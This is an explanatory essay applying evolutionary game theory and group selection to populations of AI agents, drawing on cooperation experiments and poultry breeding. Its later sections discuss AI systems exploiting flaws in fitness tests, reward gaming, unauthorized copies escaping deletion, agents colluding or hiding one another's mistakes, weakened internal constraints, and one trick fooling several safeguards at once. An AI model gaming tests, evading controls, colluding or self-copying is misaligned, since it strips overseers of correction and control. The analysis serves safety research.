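Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner’s dilemma*, compare two kinds of AI agent in a population of people who tend to copy whoever earns more. "Samaritan" AI helps everyone, while "Discriminatory" AI helps only those who cooperate. Samaritan AI leaves the advantage of defecting at c, so it raises cooperation only because people copy it. Discriminatory AI changes what people earn. If it makes up a share α of the population, cooperators receive αb more than defectors do, so cooperating pays when

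αb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with the share of discriminating agents in place of relatedness. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, the preprint of the same study, give an equation for very large populations. With b = 3 and c = 1, it predicts these shares of people who cooperate in the long run:

| AI share of population | Intensity of selection (β) | With Samaritan AI | With Discriminatory AI |
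|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| **10%** | 1 | 6% | 0% |
| **40%** | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| **40%** | 1 | 39% | 100% |

Samaritans are the better choice where people take little notice of who earns more, and Discriminators are better where people take a lot of notice, provided there are enough of them. The share of Discriminators needed is 33% if they never misjudge anyone, and would rise to 42% if they misjudged one person in ten.

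Zimmaro and colleagues find that when people can tell which players are AI, there is more cooperation if they ignore the AI's earnings when deciding whether to copy it. With 10% Samaritans and β = 1, the equation gives 12% cooperation instead of 6%.

Bots can also change who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. In some networks, simple bots with only local information intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation usually declines over time in such games, but with these bots it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, a better result than with other bot strategies. The shape of a network may matter less for cooperation than whether the network can be changed. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri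 and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people contributed about as much in separate cliques as in a random network.

An agent that always cooperates may not be the best partner for people. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and an exchange of messages each round. In the main experiment, participants knew whether they were playing with people or machines. They cooperated as much with other people as with "fair" agents, which put slightly more weight on their own interest than on the common interest. They cooperated significantly less with agents that simply aimed to help their partners, although those agents consistently kept their promises.

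Participants' expectations may explain the difference better than retaliation, since no agent could punish a defector in a later round. Participants who met fair agents thought that most other participants were cooperating, while those who met always-cooperative agents were divided. Human cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke promises, but that comparison pools agents with different personalities, so it doesn't show that breaking promises helps.

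Culture also affects how much people cooperate with AI agents. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that about 600 people in Japan cooperated with AI agents as much as with people, while a similar number of Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people.

AI agents also take advantage of generous partners. In the disaster game that Huynh and colleagues used, each of six agents has 40 units, and a fair share is 20. Grok 4.20 usually contributed about 35. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 when it played with copies of itself, but only 10.5 when the other five agents were Grok. One Grok agent helped five Qwen3-235B agents reach the target in most games, which groups made up only of Qwen agents almost never did. But every other model earned more than Grok when playing with it, so a market that favoured high earners would tend to remove the agent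 that had helped the group reach the target.

### Selecting whole teams

Poultry breeders have faced a similar problem, because a hen in a shared cage may lay well partly by keeping others from the food or injuring them. Breeding from the best individual layers may therefore produce more aggressive hens. William Muir and colleagues instead put nine hens with the same father in each cage and kept or rejected the family according to how the group performed, as *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes. The death rate fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. The cages also produced more eggs, since surviving hens go on laying.

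*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* compares two lines of quail with limited access to food. In one line, breeders selected only for each bird's genetic effect on its own weight. The birds got no heavier, and more of them died. In the other line, they also counted each bird's effect on its cage-mates, and weight rose by about half a gram per hatch over 23 rounds of selection.

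AI developers could apply the same accounting to agents that work in teams of four. Suppose version A completes 10 tasks itself but makes each of its three teammates complete 2 fewer, perhaps by leaving mistakes for them to fix. It adds 10 − 6 = 4 tasks to the team's total. Version B completes 8 and helps each teammate complete 1 more, so it adds 8 + 3 = 11. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, poultry scientists call an animal's influence on its own performance its direct effect and its influence on others its associative effect. In these terms, A has a direct effect of 10 and an associative effect of −6. If both versions work in the same teams, A ranks first individually, but a team of four As completes 16 tasks and a team of four Bs completes 44.

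In a mixed team, replacing one A with a B changes the team's total by only 7, which is harder to detect among the differences between teammates. Selection on mixed groups can still work. In Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles, selecting whole groups changed population size even though the groups were formed at random, while selecting individuals had no effect. Unlike animal breeders, AI developers can also rerun a task with one agent replaced and measure how much the others' work changes.

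*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* explains that group selection works best when groups are small, consist of relatives and rarely exchange members, and when no survivors of a failed group join new ones. For AI agents, the last condition means discarding the whole losing team instead of moving its highest scorer to another team, since that agent may have scored well by making its teammates fail. Willis and colleagues found that groups of four did better than groups of 64. They suggest testing whether default instructions that favour collective welfare could improve the outcome in large groups.

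Muir's breeders could measure nearly everything they cared about inside the cage. A team of AI agents also affects customers, rival teams and the public. If the team's score leaves out these effects, selection could favour agents that hide one another's mistakes or cheat together. Developers would have to subtract harm to outsiders from the score. They would also have to test agents in teams with people and other models, or they might breed agents that cooperate only with their own copies.

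### When more cooperation lowers welfare

Rewards and fines can make cooperation advantageous without changing who works with whom, but they use up resources. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024), The Anh Han and colleagues found that such incentives can produce high cooperation while social welfare falls.

Suppose b is 1.5 and c is 1, so full cooperation is worth 0.5 points per agent in each round. An institution has to pay each cooperator more than 1 point per round to cancel the advantage of defecting. If it pays 1.1 points and spends another 0.55 per agent checking who cooperated, everyone cooperates, but the agents and the institution together are 0.05 points per agent worse off than if nobody did.

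Fines can be cheaper than rewards because nobody has to pay them once everyone cooperates. However, the checks must continue, and mistakes will still lead to fines. How long an incentive must last depends on the game. In a stag hunt, an institution can stop paying once enough agents hunt together, but in a donation game defectors would return if the payments stopped. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) cites a scheme that rewards cooperators only when the population has certain mixes of strategies. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) calculates how much an institution should spend to maximise welfare itself.

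AI agents can waste the gains from cooperation even without an institution. When all six agents in Huynh and colleagues' game were copies of Grok 4.20, they reached the target every time, but they kept contributing afterwards and ended with an average of 5 units each. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also reached the target every time and ended with 20 units each. A developer who selected models by success rate alone would miss this difference.

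### Replacing human judgment with objective tests

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris proposes objective tests. These would stop AI systems from gaining an advantage by deceiving human judges, but systems could still gain one by exploiting flaws in the tests. Even a small flaw matters, because if exploiting it raises a system's fitness from 8 to 9, systems that exploit it will go from being as common as the others to about three times as common in ten generations.

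Even a result that anyone can observe may be a poor basis for rewards. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that got a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog rescued more children and got more steaks, until people noticed that it was pushing the children in.

Harris also recommends an upper limit on fitness, which would mean capping the computing power that any program's successors can receive. In the model, a limit helps keep failed designs from remaining common, but that is not enough if a single failure can be catastrophic.

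### Controlling who can copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central control over AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". A calculation shows why partial control worries them. Suppose each unauthorized copy of an AI system becomes 20 copies between searches. If every search deletes 99% of them, an average of 0.2 copies remain for each original, and the line dies out. But a variant that escapes deletion 10% of the time leaves an average of 2 copies for each original, so its numbers double from one search to the next while the others die out.

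Control doesn't have to be complete, however. If each copy turns into m copies between searches, a variant dies out as long as people delete more than 1 − 1/m of its copies in each search. With m = 20, the threshold is 95%, and faster copying pushes it closer to 100%. It is hard to stay above the threshold for every variant, including those that nobody has seen yet.

Central control has dangers of its own. Hendrycks warns that a powerful group or a repressive regime could build its own values into an advanced AI system. A central authority that selected for the wrong trait would make the same mistake in every lineage at once. Müller and colleagues themselves argue that controlled breeding can go wrong because behavioural tests miss rare failures, so better tests would still be needed even with control over copying.

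Rana and Singh propose auditing AI deployments for the ingredients of evolution to decide where strict control is necessary. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, fine-tuning add-ons, merges and reward models. For release, they would require that agents not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, that each variant have a signature its developer can revoke, and that agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

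Most of these conditions are prohibitions, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. They offer no data on whether auditors would agree or whether the audit would predict which deployments begin to evolve. Researchers could test the audit on agent populations with known histories. The ratio R that Hu and colleagues derived for cheating is closer to a measurable threshold, because a rare cheat spreads when R exceeds 1. Lineage records would be useful even if the thresholds were wrong, because the records would show which versions left descendants.

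### Constraints inside agents and institutions around them

Hendrycks suggests giving agents an artificial conscience, a separate module that would examine the actions an agent is considering and block unacceptable ones, even when nobody was watching. But a weaker conscience leaves an agent more options, so owners under competitive pressure may weaken it. Hendrycks also considers requiring agents to report their beliefs honestly, so that people could ask about their plans. An agent that sincerely but wrongly believed a dangerous plan was safe would meet this requirement, and selection could favour this kind of self-deception.

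Selection is also slow to remove behaviour that rarely appears. If a version misbehaves in 1% of tests, and developers halve the number of its copies when they notice, it loses only 0.5% of its copies on average. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

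Institutions could deal with agents whose internal constraints fail. Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that would stop any single system from seizing control, much as human groups unite against a would-be tyrant. The coalition could not stop a system stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against people. Hendrycks therefore wants the members' ability to spread to depend on people, but expects selection to favour systems that get around this dependence.

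Hendrycks also recommends regulating AI like aviation, where an authority approves each new design before it enters service. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades. But AI regulators might not be able to learn from a catastrophe the way aviation regulators learned from crashes.

More controversially, Hendrycks recommends giving AI systems no rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread. Withholding rights could be a serious wrong if some of those systems turned out to have interests that matter morally. Hendrycks would reduce that risk by not building systems that can suffer, but developers would need a way to tell which systems can.

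Hendrycks advises using several safeguards at once because each has weaknesses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous systems, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. But selection favours systems that get through, and one trick might fool a human judge, an automated test and a program that inspects the system's internals. If 1% of dangerous systems have such a trick, at least ten times as many get through. Developers could look for this problem by checking whether systems that get past one safeguard are unusually likely to get past the others.
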